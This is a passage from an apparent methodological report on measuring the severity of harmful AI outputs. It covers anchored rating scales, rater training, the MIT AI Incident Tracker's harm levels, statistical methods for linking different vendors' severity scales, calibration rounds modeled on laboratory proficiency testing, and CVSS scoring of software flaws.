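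The National Research Council describes a 1973 study of 537 department-store managers that compared anchored scales, whose levels are defined by described behavior, with a format in which raters reported how often a manager showed each behavior. The anchored scales produced less leniency and less "halo", the tendency to give a person similar scores on everything. In a 1978 laboratory study, people used carefully designed anchored scales to rate videotaped performances. Their ratings correlated with an expert panel's at 0.69 for managers and 0.64 for recruiters, higher than studies in real workplaces usually find.

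Later studies gave weaker support for the advantage of behavior-based scales over simpler formats. Later researchers cite Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis's 1975 review for the conclusion that format has little effect on reliability or validity. Landy and Farr argued in 1980 that the search for formats with fewer rating errors had reached diminishing returns, and that researchers should study how raters process information. In 1991, the National Research Council reported that several reviews agreed that format matters very little as long as the dimensions and anchors are clearly defined. It found "no compelling evidence" that behavior-based scales do meaningfully better than other scales developed with the same care.

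Kingstrom and Bass pointed out in 1981 that some studies used the BARS procedure to produce the dimensions for every format they compared. The supposedly simple scales therefore benefited from much of the same preparation, and the studies mainly tested whether printing examples next to the levels helps. They provide little evidence about how a carefully built scale compares with one written quickly. Many AI scales could be closer to the quickly written kind, including Google's, which does not describe its levels.

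The studies had other problems too:

- Researchers did not agree on what counts as a rating error. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found inconsistent definitions, calculations and methods. Halo is a good example, because an employee who gets high scores on everything may simply be good at everything.
- In many comparisons the raters and the people they rated were students and faculty members, as *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems* notes. Few sound studies used real managers and their subordinates.
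- Supervisors rate months of work from memory. They seem to store a general impression of each employee and reconstruct specific behavior from it, so a more specific form may not get more specific information out of them.

Raters of AI outputs mostly avoid the memory problem because they have the whole text available. This is a reason to expect anchors to work better for rating outputs than they did for rating employees, but a direct test is needed to establish that.

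The National Research Council reports some evidence that anchors lead raters to attend to the behaviors on the form and overlook others that matter. This problem probably does carry over to ratings of AI outputs. Someone using the medical scale might look for bad advice about treatment and miss an answer that invents a diagnosis. An LLM judge could make a similar mistake by matching superficial details, such as giving a 5 to any answer that mentions cancer and herbs. Two or three dissimilar anchors for each level should reduce this risk, though they take more work to write.

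Better anchors also can't fix ratings that people distort on purpose. Most studies of this problem found that ratings were more lenient when they affected pay or promotion than when only researchers would see them. Most raters interviewed in the US Navy said they considered the consequences of a high or low rating before filling out the form. A vendor's staff could face similar pressure if a high severity level would delay a product.

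### Training raters on cases with known scores

Training can also give raters a common standard. Early programs warned raters about errors such as leniency and halo, but the results were inconsistent. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) recounts that Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative in 1981. The trainer explains what good and poor performance look like on each dimension. Raters then practice on cases that experts have scored, compare their ratings with the experts', and discuss the differences.

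The evidence for this training is stronger than the evidence for any particular rating format. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated a 1994 meta-analysis, using more than four times as many studies, and concluded that the training effectively improves accuracy. Earlier assessments of rater training in general were less favorable. A 1986 review of 15 studies, mostly in laboratories, found small to moderate average effects on leniency and halo. In one favorable experiment from 1982, untrained raters' errors were one and a half to three times as large as those of raters who had attended a four-hour workshop. It was unclear in 1991 whether such gains last.

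Roch and colleagues also found that the training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the two that improved most was Borman's "differential accuracy", which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the correct ones. A correlation does not penalize a rater who is always one level too high, so the training may be better at teaching people which cases are worse than at teaching them exactly where level 3 ends. A vendor using a severity scale should check both skills after training.

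*Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* (2009) suggests why the training works. Trained raters' ideas of good performance were closer to a reference standard than untrained raters' ideas were, and raters with closer ideas rated more accurately. But accuracy in these studies means agreement with the experts who scored the cases, so two vendors would need to train their staff on the same cases with the same scores to share a standard.

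For an LLM judge, the nearest equivalent is to revise its instructions after comparing its ratings with experts'. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), eight models classified ten incidents by risk level under the EU's AI Act, and four agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the two experts had agreed with each other. However, the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the result could overstate how well they work on new ones. The team plans to hold back some incidents for later checks.

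### The MIT AI Incident Tracker's scale

The same tracker has a severity scale based mostly on thresholds instead of examples. It covers incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, an LLM pipeline rates each incident in 13 harm categories on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic.

Ten of the tracker's categories come from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its framework separates tangible harm, which someone can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy or democratic norms. CSET left severity to future versions of the framework, so the tracker added severity levels with measurable criteria. The tracker's three newer categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge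 or beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave a closely related scale for the ten original categories to experts in a forecasting survey. Four of its categories show what the criteria look like:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | No impact to minor violations |
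| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
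| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The numerical criteria are easy to audit because two people who know that an incident cost $3 million should both choose level 3. Thresholds can still contain mistakes. For example, a loss of $50 billion fits none of these levels because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion.

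The verbal criteria are harder to apply. In the category for differential treatment, level 2 is "clear to systemic discrimination" and level 3 is "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". Judges who rated such incidents without seeing the levels might well confuse the two, and the scaling step of the BARS procedure would show this. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the tracker's LLM departed from human ratings more often in the qualitative categories than in the quantitative ones. In spot checks of an early version with a scale from 0 to 10, the LLM's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents.

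The MIT AI Risk Initiative now describes the pipeline's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". In its June 2026 pilot, the two experts rated ten incidents, each in ten harm categories, and did not agree very well on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. Harm was probably rare in most categories, which may have lowered the kappa, but matching the experts' level of agreement is still weak evidence that a model is accurate.

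The comparison also favors the models. The pilot compared the two experts with each other, but compared the models with the experts' joint verdict. A joint verdict should contain fewer errors than one person's ratings, so a model could beat 0.31 without being better than either expert. A fairer test would compare the models and additional experts with the same joint verdict. Ten incidents is also a very small sample, and the tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, still says that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed".

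### Reported harm and harmful outputs

The tracker rates what reportedly happened, while a vendor's scale usually rates what a model produced. When the chatbot tells a cancer patient to choose herbs over surgery, the answer is a 5 on the worked example's scale, whatever the patient does. On a scale like the tracker's, the incident would get a 1 for physical harm if the patient ignored the advice and a 3 if the patient died. A vendor therefore can't use incident ratings directly to calibrate its output ratings, but it could use them to check, over many cases, whether outputs rated more severe tend to lead to worse consequences.

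Even that check would need care, because reports are a skewed sample of harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that databases built on news stories over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. Slow and diffuse harms are often missing. The tracker's scale also omits these harms by design, since it rates single incidents and not effects, such as job losses, that build up across many events.

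The way a database divides events into entries can change the severity level too. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. Suppose a faulty system exposes the data of 800 people at each of ten hospitals. Each breach would be at level 2 in the privacy column above if it had its own entry, but a single entry covering all 8,000 people would be at level 3. Output ratings have a similar problem because a rater can grade each message separately or the conversation as a whole.

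### What it costs to write and maintain anchors

A vendor has to write anchors for each harm category. With 13 categories, five levels and only one anchor per level, it would need 65 anchors that pass both tests. If a third of the drafts passed, it would have to write about 195, and more if the ones that passed clustered at a few levels. Thresholds take less work to write because the same type of criterion, such as the number of people affected, works in several categories. But a single chatbot answer usually has no death toll or dollar loss to measure, so a scale for outputs probably needs examples.

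Anchors also become outdated as medical guidance and views about what counts as harassment change. New kinds of output may not resemble any existing anchor. All the anchors in the worked example are pieces of advice, so they would be little help in grading an AI agent that cancels a user's prescription without being asked. Raters would have to guess which advice is equally bad, and their guesses would differ.

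In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced its 0–10 scale with a 1–5 scale, rewrote definitions to remove ambiguities, and reclassified every incident to make old and new ratings consistent. It later added three categories. Reclassifying everything is feasible when an LLM does the rating, and vendors could do the same with stored outputs. If a vendor changes its level definitions without re-rating old outputs, a rise in level 4 ratings could come from the new wording alone.

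It would be sensible to review anchors on a fixed schedule and to use the old version alongside the new one for a while. If raters grade the same outputs with both versions, the vendor can see how much the change moved the levels. This is much easier if the vendor has kept the original incidents and the judges' ratings as well as the final wording.

### Can equal levels in different categories mean equal harm?

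Each of the tracker's scales is only meant to compare incidents within its own category. Mylius writes that "we do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". A manager could therefore be wrong to assume that a 3 for financial loss is as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

The thresholds make it hard to defend the idea that equal levels mean equal harm. Level 2 excludes loss of life, so "casualties" can be read as deaths. Level 3 then runs from 1 to 99 deaths and from $1 million to $100 million. If those ranges are equivalent, one death corresponds to about $1 million at both ends. At the top of level 4, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each, so the implied price of a life falls by a factor of 100 within a single level. Nobody chose these prices, which appear only when the columns are compared.

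MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm. This rule is convenient, but it treats a level 4 financial loss as worse than a level 3 death toll, so a loss of $150 million would rank above an accident that killed 90 people.

An earlier severity scale in the AI Incident Database describes several harms at each level instead of using separate columns. "Severe" covers a small number of people killed or gravely injured, as well as the disruption of civil liberties or of financial, property, social or political interests on at least a regional or national scale. The scale thus explicitly treats these harms as equally severe, which lets critics dispute the comparison. But the definition also counts harm that nearly occurred, so a near miss and a death can get the same level.

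Statistical methods can't supply the missing equivalence. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) compares ten harm categories using the tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents. It treats the levels as ordinal and uses versions of the Gini index, a measure of inequality, that handle several dimensions at once. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms had the most concentrated distributions of severity ratings, and the paper suggests only that these categories may deserve a closer look. A concentrated distribution doesn't show that a category's harms are severe, because a category in which almost every incident is negligible could also have one.

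A vendor that wants levels to be comparable across harm categories has to ask people to compare the categories directly. In the scaling step, the same judges could rate medical advice, harassment and privacy incidents on one scale. The spread of their ratings would show which comparisons they agree on. They might agree that advice likely to kill a patient is worse than a leaked email address, but disagree about whether months of harassment are worse than a broken wrist that heals badly. Where they disagree, the vendor could still choose an equivalence as a matter of policy, as long as it publishes the choice and the judges' ratings. Otherwise it should report each category separately and avoid adding or averaging levels across categories.

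## Converting one vendor's levels into another's

Even if two vendors describe their levels well, someone still has to work out which levels correspond. Test makers have the same problem with exams that cover the same subject. They solve it by linking, which means collecting scores on both exams and fitting a function that converts one score into the other. In the simplest design, the same people take both exams. For AI harm, both vendors would rate the same collection of outputs, called a reference set. This collection is much larger than the few fixed cases among which vignette recoding places an output.

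The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) compares linking exam scores to converting temperatures. A reading of 35 degrees Celsius always equals 95 degrees Fahrenheit, but a link between two exams gives only an estimate, partly because the exams emphasize different skills. Vendors' severity scales also differ in emphasis, so converting a level from one scale to another will give only an estimate.

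### Matching means and spreads

Suppose vendors A and B both rate 200 outputs. A uses a scale from 0 to 4, and its ratings have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. B uses a scale from 0 to 7, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Linear linking treats two levels as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from their own vendor's mean. A's level $a$ then converts to

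$$b = 3.5 + \frac{1.5}{1.0}\,(a - 2.0).$$

A's 3 is one standard deviation above A's mean, so it converts to 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 on B's scale. The inverse formula converts B's 5 back to A's 3.

Regression, which predicts B's level from A's, lacks this symmetry because it multiplies the slope by the correlation between the two sets of ratings. With a correlation of 0.8, it predicts a B level of 4.7 from A's 3, but an A level of 2.64 from B's 4.7. Regression is better for predicting how B would rate a particular output, but in a table of equivalent levels it would pull the converted levels toward the average.

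### Matching percentiles

The linear formula is poorly suited to ordered levels. It converts A's 2 to 3.5, which is not a level on B's scale. It also relies on means and standard deviations, which treat the steps between levels as equal.

Percentile matching, which test makers call equipercentile linking, needs only the order. It lines up each vendor's ratings from mildest to most severe and pairs the levels that fall at the same point in the line. Suppose B gave its levels 0 to 7 to 5, 10, 40, 45, 45, 40, 10 and 5 outputs. Matching the middle of each of A's levels gives this table:

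| A's level | Outputs | Position in A's ratings | Matching level on B's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0–5% | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 60 | 5–35% | 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 35–65% | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 65–95% | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 95–100% | 6 or 7 |

The middle of A's level 3 is at 80%, which falls within B's level 5 (72.5% to 92.5%), so the two levels match. The linear formula gives the same answer here because the two distributions have similar shapes.

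The methods give different results if B renames its top level from 7 to 10. B's mean and standard deviation rise, although no output has become more harmful. The linear formula now converts A's 3 to 5.3 and A's 4 to 7.0, a level B no longer has. Percentile matching still pairs A's 3 with B's 5.

However, percentile matching needs more data. In the example, B's top level rests on only five outputs. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested several conversions on essay grading, where 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' average strictness differed by up to 219 points, although all of them correlated about equally well with human scores. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to fit each conversion and tested it on other essays:

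| Conversion | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Shifting the mean | 160 |
| Matching mean and spread | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 178 |

Percentile matching did worst of the three conversions because it fitted quirks of the 100 essays. This problem might be smaller for a severity scale with eight levels, which has fewer steps to fit, but estimates for the rarest levels would still be poor. Even the best conversion removed only about a fifth of the error. The rest came from disagreement about individual essays and noise in the human scores, which conversion can't fix.

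Both methods also use only how often each vendor assigns each level, so they would produce an equally tidy table even if A and B ranked the 200 outputs in opposite orders. Anyone who publishes a conversion should therefore also publish a grid showing how often each of A's levels coincided with each of B's.

### When one conversion does not fit every harm

Now suppose that half of the 200 outputs are hate speech and half concern self-harm. A's ratings have the same mean and spread in both halves. B's ratings average 4.4 on hate speech and 2.6 on self-harm, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each. Across all 200 outputs, B's ratings still have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

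| Outputs used | Conversion | A's 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | $3.5 + 1.5\,(a-2)$ | 5.0 |
| Hate speech | $4.4 + 1.2\,(a-2)$ | 5.6 |
| Self-harm | $2.6 + 1.2\,(a-2)$ | 3.8 |

If B blocks outputs at level 5 and above, it would typically let through a self-harm output that A rates 3, because B would rate it about 4. The pooled conversion instead predicts that B would block it. Percentile matching on the pooled ratings would have the same flaw.

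The problem would be hard to detect from the overall correlation, which could be as high as 0.80 in this example. When Virginia changed its testing program in 1997, it found a correlation of 0.81 between two mathematics tests and judged them similar enough to link.

The better check is to fit the conversion separately for each group and compare the results. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced two measures of how much a linking function varies between groups, both based on root-mean-square differences. In the example, the pooled conversion of A's 3 is off by 0.6 for hate speech and 1.2 for self-harm. The root mean square of those errors is 0.95, almost a full level on B's scale.

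Real tests have this problem as well. When researchers linked a North Carolina mathematics test to the national assessment, they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The link was accurate enough for statewide averages but not for individual students. A pooled conversion between AI vendors might likewise be adequate for comparing overall totals but wrong for a single category. Using a separate conversion for each category avoids this error, but each conversion is then based on fewer outputs.

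### Why this is linking and not equating

Equating is the strictest form of linking. After equating, two scores are interchangeable for any purpose. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements:

- Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying quality.
- People take them under the same conditions.
- Both are highly and equally reliable.
- It makes no difference to a test taker which one they take.
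- The same conversion holds in every subgroup.
- The conversion works equally well in both directions.

Even good exams never meet all of these requirements perfectly, and AI vendors' scales fall much further short, starting with the construct they measure. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tried to convert OpenAI's self-harm scores, which express confidence, into four clinical levels (indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt) using hand-set cut-offs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The scores for ideation and behavior overlapped, so no fixed cut-off could separate them cleanly.

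Reliability matters because measurement errors can help those who expect a bad result. The National Research Council repeats the old testing lore that a student who expects to fail should choose the less reliable exam, because its larger errors give a better chance of passing by luck. A developer whose model often produces severely harmful outputs would have a similar reason to prefer a less reliable rating system.

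A conversion between vendors can support a claim such as "on hate speech, vendor A's level 3 is about as severe as vendor B's level 5", but it can't justify replacing A's rating of a particular output with B's. If vendors won't rate the same outputs, a panel could match their levels by judgment. Test makers call this social moderation, and it supports only very general comparisons.

### The many-facet Rasch model

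With more than two vendors, pairwise conversions multiply quickly. Ten vendors would need 45 of them. A many-facet Rasch model instead puts every output and every rater on one common scale. In its simplest form,

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \tau_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a rater assigns level $k$ to an output, $\theta$ is the output's severity, $\alpha$ is the rater's strictness, and $\tau_k$ is the boundary between levels $k-1$ and $k$. As in exam marking, a strict rater gives low scores, so a high $\alpha$ means that the rater is reluctant to call outputs harmful.

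Suppose an output has $\theta = 2.0$ and the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is 1.5. For a rater with $\alpha = 0$, the log-odds are 0.5, so the rater chooses 3 over 2 about 62% of the time. For a rater with $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds are −0.5, so the rater chooses 3 over 2 about 38% of the time. The model estimates $\theta$, $\alpha$ and the boundaries together from the ratings. Raters don't all have to grade the same outputs, as long as shared outputs connect them. Vendors with different scales would each need their own boundaries.

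Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 50,070 comments from 11,143 people and applied the model to them in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. Sachdeva and Boudol later reused these ratings. The 2020 version of the model subtracts another term, $\delta_i$, for each of the ten survey questions, because a comment has to be much more hateful to score highly on "genocide" than on "disrespect". Each person rated 26 comments, including six from a reference set of 70, which had ten comments for each of seven levels from supportive to genocidal speech. These shared comments helped link the ratings of people who otherwise read different material.

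The main benefit was a continuous hate score adjusted for who rated each comment. Its reliability was 94%, which suggests the scores could distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The researchers over-sampled hateful and supportive comments, which makes comments easier to tell apart, so reliability could be lower for ordinary posts.

The model also handled disagreement between raters. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for all ten questions, but under a Rasch model, raters can disagree as long as each one is consistent. The researchers removed raters who were inconsistent, rushed or failed other quality checks, which left 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments. They also merged response options that raters could not use consistently, which reduced four of the questions, including those on violence and genocide,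 from five levels to two.

The gain in prediction was small. A language model trained on the ten questions, with the Rasch formula applied to its answers, produced scores that correlated with the hate scores at 0.843. The same type of model trained directly on the hate scores reached 0.839. Because the hate scores are the standard in both cases, neither figure shows that those scores are right.

A single strictness value per rater can also be too simple, because a rater's strictness can depend on whom a comment targets. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto et al., 2022) compared ratings of comments about Black people with ratings of equally hateful comments about white people. The typical Black rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black, while the typical white rater's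 odds were 0.97 times as high.

Language models vary in the same way. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine models on comments about 14 groups and found significant shifts in strictness for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine gave high ratings more readily when a comment targeted Muslims, and most gave them less readily when it targeted gay people. Analysts can add a term for each combination of rater and group, just as they can fit separate linear conversions for hate speech and self-harm, but each added term requires more shared ratings to estimate.

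Whose ratings define the scale also matters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to people's and language models' ratings of text summaries. Separately fitted scales have no common zero point, so they must be linked before their levels can be compared. Sachdeva and Boudol linked a human scale and a language-model scale through the survey question about sentiment. The milder questions then had similar spacing on both scales, but dehumanization, violence and genocide were much farther apart on the language-model scale. A conversion fitted to mild outputs could therefore be badly wrong for severe ones.

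### Best-worst scaling

Raters can also order outputs without using levels. In best-worst scaling, each rater sees a small set of outputs, usually four, and picks the most harmful and the least harmful. If a rater picks W as most harmful and Z as least harmful from W, X, Y and Z, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except X against Y. Each output appears in several sets. Its score is the number of times raters picked it as most harmful minus the number of times they picked it as least harmful, divided by the number of times it appeared.

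This removes differences in how raters use levels, because raters don't assign any. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) takes a similar approach to automated judges with incompatible scales. It mostly checks whether a judge scores harmful responses above harmless ones, regardless of the exact scores.

The drawback of best-worst scaling is that it ranks outputs without setting cut-offs. Even in a set of four mild insults, raters have to pick one as the worst. A vendor that wants to block "high" outputs would have to decide where in the ranking "high" begins. The method is therefore more useful for ordering a reference set than for replacing vendors' levels.

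### A calibration round modeled on laboratory testing

Laboratories have a routine way to check whether their measurements agree, called interlaboratory comparison. An organizer sends each one a portion of the same sample, such as water with a known amount of lead, without revealing the amount. Each laboratory measures its portion as it would a customer's, and the organizer compares the results. If the organizer judges the results against criteria set in advance, the comparison is called proficiency testing (Piyaratanavarasakul and Ekachampaka, 2024, *Comparison of General Requirements for the Competence of Proficiency Testing Provider*). An international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organizers' competence and impartiality (IEC, 2023). ANSI's *What Is ISO 17043?* calls proficiency testing an essential part of accrediting laboratories.

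AI vendors could hold a similar round:

1. An independent organizer chooses the harm categories and decides exactly what vendors will grade, such as each response together with its prompt. It also publishes the method of analysis before anyone submits ratings.
2. The organizer collects 400 outputs from several vendors' models, 100 in each of four categories. They run from harmless to severe, with plenty near the levels where filters start blocking.
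3. A panel grades every output independently. The organizer records the median level and the spread.
4. The organizer sends the outputs to every vendor in random order, without the panel's levels and with a few hidden duplicates.
5. Each vendor grades them with its normal rating system and settings, and reports the exact version of any model or instructions it used. It submits its ratings before seeing anyone else's.
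6. The organizer fits a conversion for each category on 75 outputs and tests it on the other 25.
7. The organizer publishes the conversions, their errors and the date by which vendors must repeat the round.

The test in step 6 should report how often the converted level was exactly right, how often it was within one level, and how often it fell on the correct side of the blocking threshold. The last figure can be poor even when the others are good. In Sunkavalli's study, one strict model failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Shifting the model's mean cut this to 10%, but the model then passed 16% that should have failed.

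*Safety-Flag* (2026) already does part of this for yes-or-no decisions. It gives every model the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks. But it fixes the prompt too, so it tests the models and not the rating systems that vendors run. For one dataset, it also drops the items that people rated 3 out of 5, which a calibration round would need because blocking decisions are hardest in the middle of the scale.

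The comparison with laboratories is imperfect because water contains a definite amount of lead, while the level assigned to an output is a panel's judgment. The organizer should therefore treat a vendor's departure from that level as an error only where the panel's members closely agreed.

### Model updates and new judges

A conversion describes particular versions of two rating systems. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer language models, and strictness changed significantly in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Someone who switched models without noticing would have concluded that students' writing had become much worse. If a vendor's harm judge changed that much, the vendor's products could suddenly appear safer or more dangerous.

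This is scale drift, and changing the instructions can also cause it. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the ranking of the models by strictness barely changed in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

Vendors can guard against drift by fixing the exact version of the judge and regrading a small set of outputs on a schedule. Regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100. On average, refitting the conversion on 100 essays removed almost all of the 133-point shift. Fixing the version works only while the provider keeps it available, and one of the 12 models became inaccessible partway through the study.

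If calibration takes too long, its results can be useless by the time they are released. In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight reading tests at the request of the US Congress. It cost $1 million and involved more than 200,000 students. The National Research Council still considers it a model of how to develop a link, but its results were obsolete on release, mainly because the tests had changed. AI vendors update their systems far more often than publishers revised reading tests, so a modest calibration every few months would be more useful than a very thorough one every few years.

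The reference set can go out of date just as anchors can, so each round should include recent kinds of output, such as the actions of AI agents.

### Leaked reference items

Like vignettes, reference outputs stop being useful once a rating system has learned them. This can happen by accident, as when published items end up in training data, but high stakes also give vendors a motive to tune their systems to these outputs. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests, which had consequences for schools, than on the national assessment, which had none. The National Research Council warns that links between such tests become inaccurate over time.

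One way to look for leaks is to give a model the start of an item and see whether it can reproduce the rest. Sunkavalli did this with the first 150 words of essays, using newly written essays for comparison, and found no sign of memorization. The test doesn't work on classifiers that don't generate text, and it could miss a model that has learned an item's level but not its wording.

Hidden outputs are safer, but a vendor has to see an output to grade it, so every output is exposed after one round. The organizer can limit the damage by rotating them. If it replaces a quarter of the 400 outputs each round, each one is used for four rounds. The organizer can use the 300 older outputs to place the 100 new ones on the existing scale, which is how test makers expand what Moses calls a calibrated item pool. If a vendor matches the panel much better on old outputs than on new ones of similar severity,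 it has probably learned the old ones.

Rotation requires panelists to rate new outputs every round, which takes about 83 hours of their time if ten panelists spend five minutes on each of 100 outputs. Small errors also build up as each round is linked to the one before. If each link has an independent error of 0.1 levels, the total error after nine links is typically about 0.3 levels. Keeping a few outputs for longer reduces this error but gives vendors more time to learn them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the panel's levels were sensible, though the organizer could publish outputs once it retires them, apart from any that are dangerous.

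### Outputs too dangerous to share

A mistaken conversion would matter most at the top levels of a severity scale. But those levels include outputs that nobody should circulate, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, and child sexual abuse images, which are illegal for most organizations even to possess.

For dangerous text, vendors could install their rating systems in a secure facility and export only the ratings. This preserves a true common reference set, but it is expensive, requires cleared staff, exposes vendors' software to the facility's operator and would be hard to repeat after every update.

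A cheaper option is to use stand-ins, such as equally detailed instructions for making a harmless chemical, and have raters grade them as if the product were dangerous. A rating system that responds to the names of dangerous substances could rate a stand-in quite differently from the original, so the organizer would need to compare at least a few stand-ins with their originals in a secure setting.

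Vendors could also leave the most dangerous outputs out of the conversion, state the highest level it covers, and report their own unconverted ratings above that level. Extending the formula upward would be risky, given how far the human and language-model scales diverged on the most serious questions about hate speech.

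## Severity scores in software security and medicine

Software security and cancer medicine adopted shared severity scales long ago, and researchers have since measured how consistently people apply them. Their results suggest what might happen if AI vendors agreed on a single written scale.

### How CVSS scores a software flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A US government advisory council commissioned it in 2003. FIRST, a nonprofit association of security response teams, has owned it since 2005, and a group of experts, many from technology companies, maintains it. Some of the 2026 jailbreak scales borrow the structure of CVSS. The current edition is FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), but the main user study and the published test of the formula cover version 3.1.

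In version 3.1, an evaluator answers eight questions, called the base metrics, about a flaw. Each answer except the one on scope has a fixed number, and *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists these numbers. The last column gives the answers for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

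| Metric | Question | Possible answers | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can someone attack? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 | Network |
| Attack complexity | Does the attack need special preparation? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 | Low |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 | None |
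| User interaction | Does someone else have to do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 | None |
| Scope | Can the damage cross a security boundary? | Unchanged, changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much secret data is exposed? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | High |
| Integrity | How much data can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | None |
| Availability | How much of the service can the attacker shut down? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | None |

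The formula first combines the last three answers, $c$, $i$ and $a$, into an impact score. If the scope is unchanged, this is

$$\text{impact} = 6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)\bigr].$$

It then multiplies the first four answers to get a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit:

$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times \text{vector} \times \text{complexity} \times \text{privileges} \times \text{interaction}.$$

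The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. For Heartbleed, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the exploitability is 3.89, which add up to 7.48 and give a score of 7.5. If the scope is changed, the formula uses a different impact equation, raises two of the numbers for privileges and multiplies the sum by 1.08.

Each range of scores also has a severity rating: 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10 critical. Heartbleed is therefore rated high, but it scored only 5.0 under version 2, according to Cobb's (2015) comparison of the two versions. In the same comparison, the score for a flaw in Adobe Acrobat fell from 9.3 to 7.8. Neither flaw had changed, so a CVSS score is hard to interpret without its version number.

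More than half of Heartbleed's CVSS score comes from how easy the attack is rather than how much damage it does. FIRST rates remote attacks as more severe because more people could carry them out, but the number of possible attackers is closer to likelihood than to what AI content scales call severity. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalog of known flaws, nevertheless warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Carnegie Mellon researchers, whose criticism appears in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, say many organizations use it as one anyway.

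### 196 evaluators and the same eight flaws

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who use CVSS at work give the same flaw the same score. The 196 participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and about half rated themselves advanced or expert. Each scored four of eight real flaws from short written descriptions.

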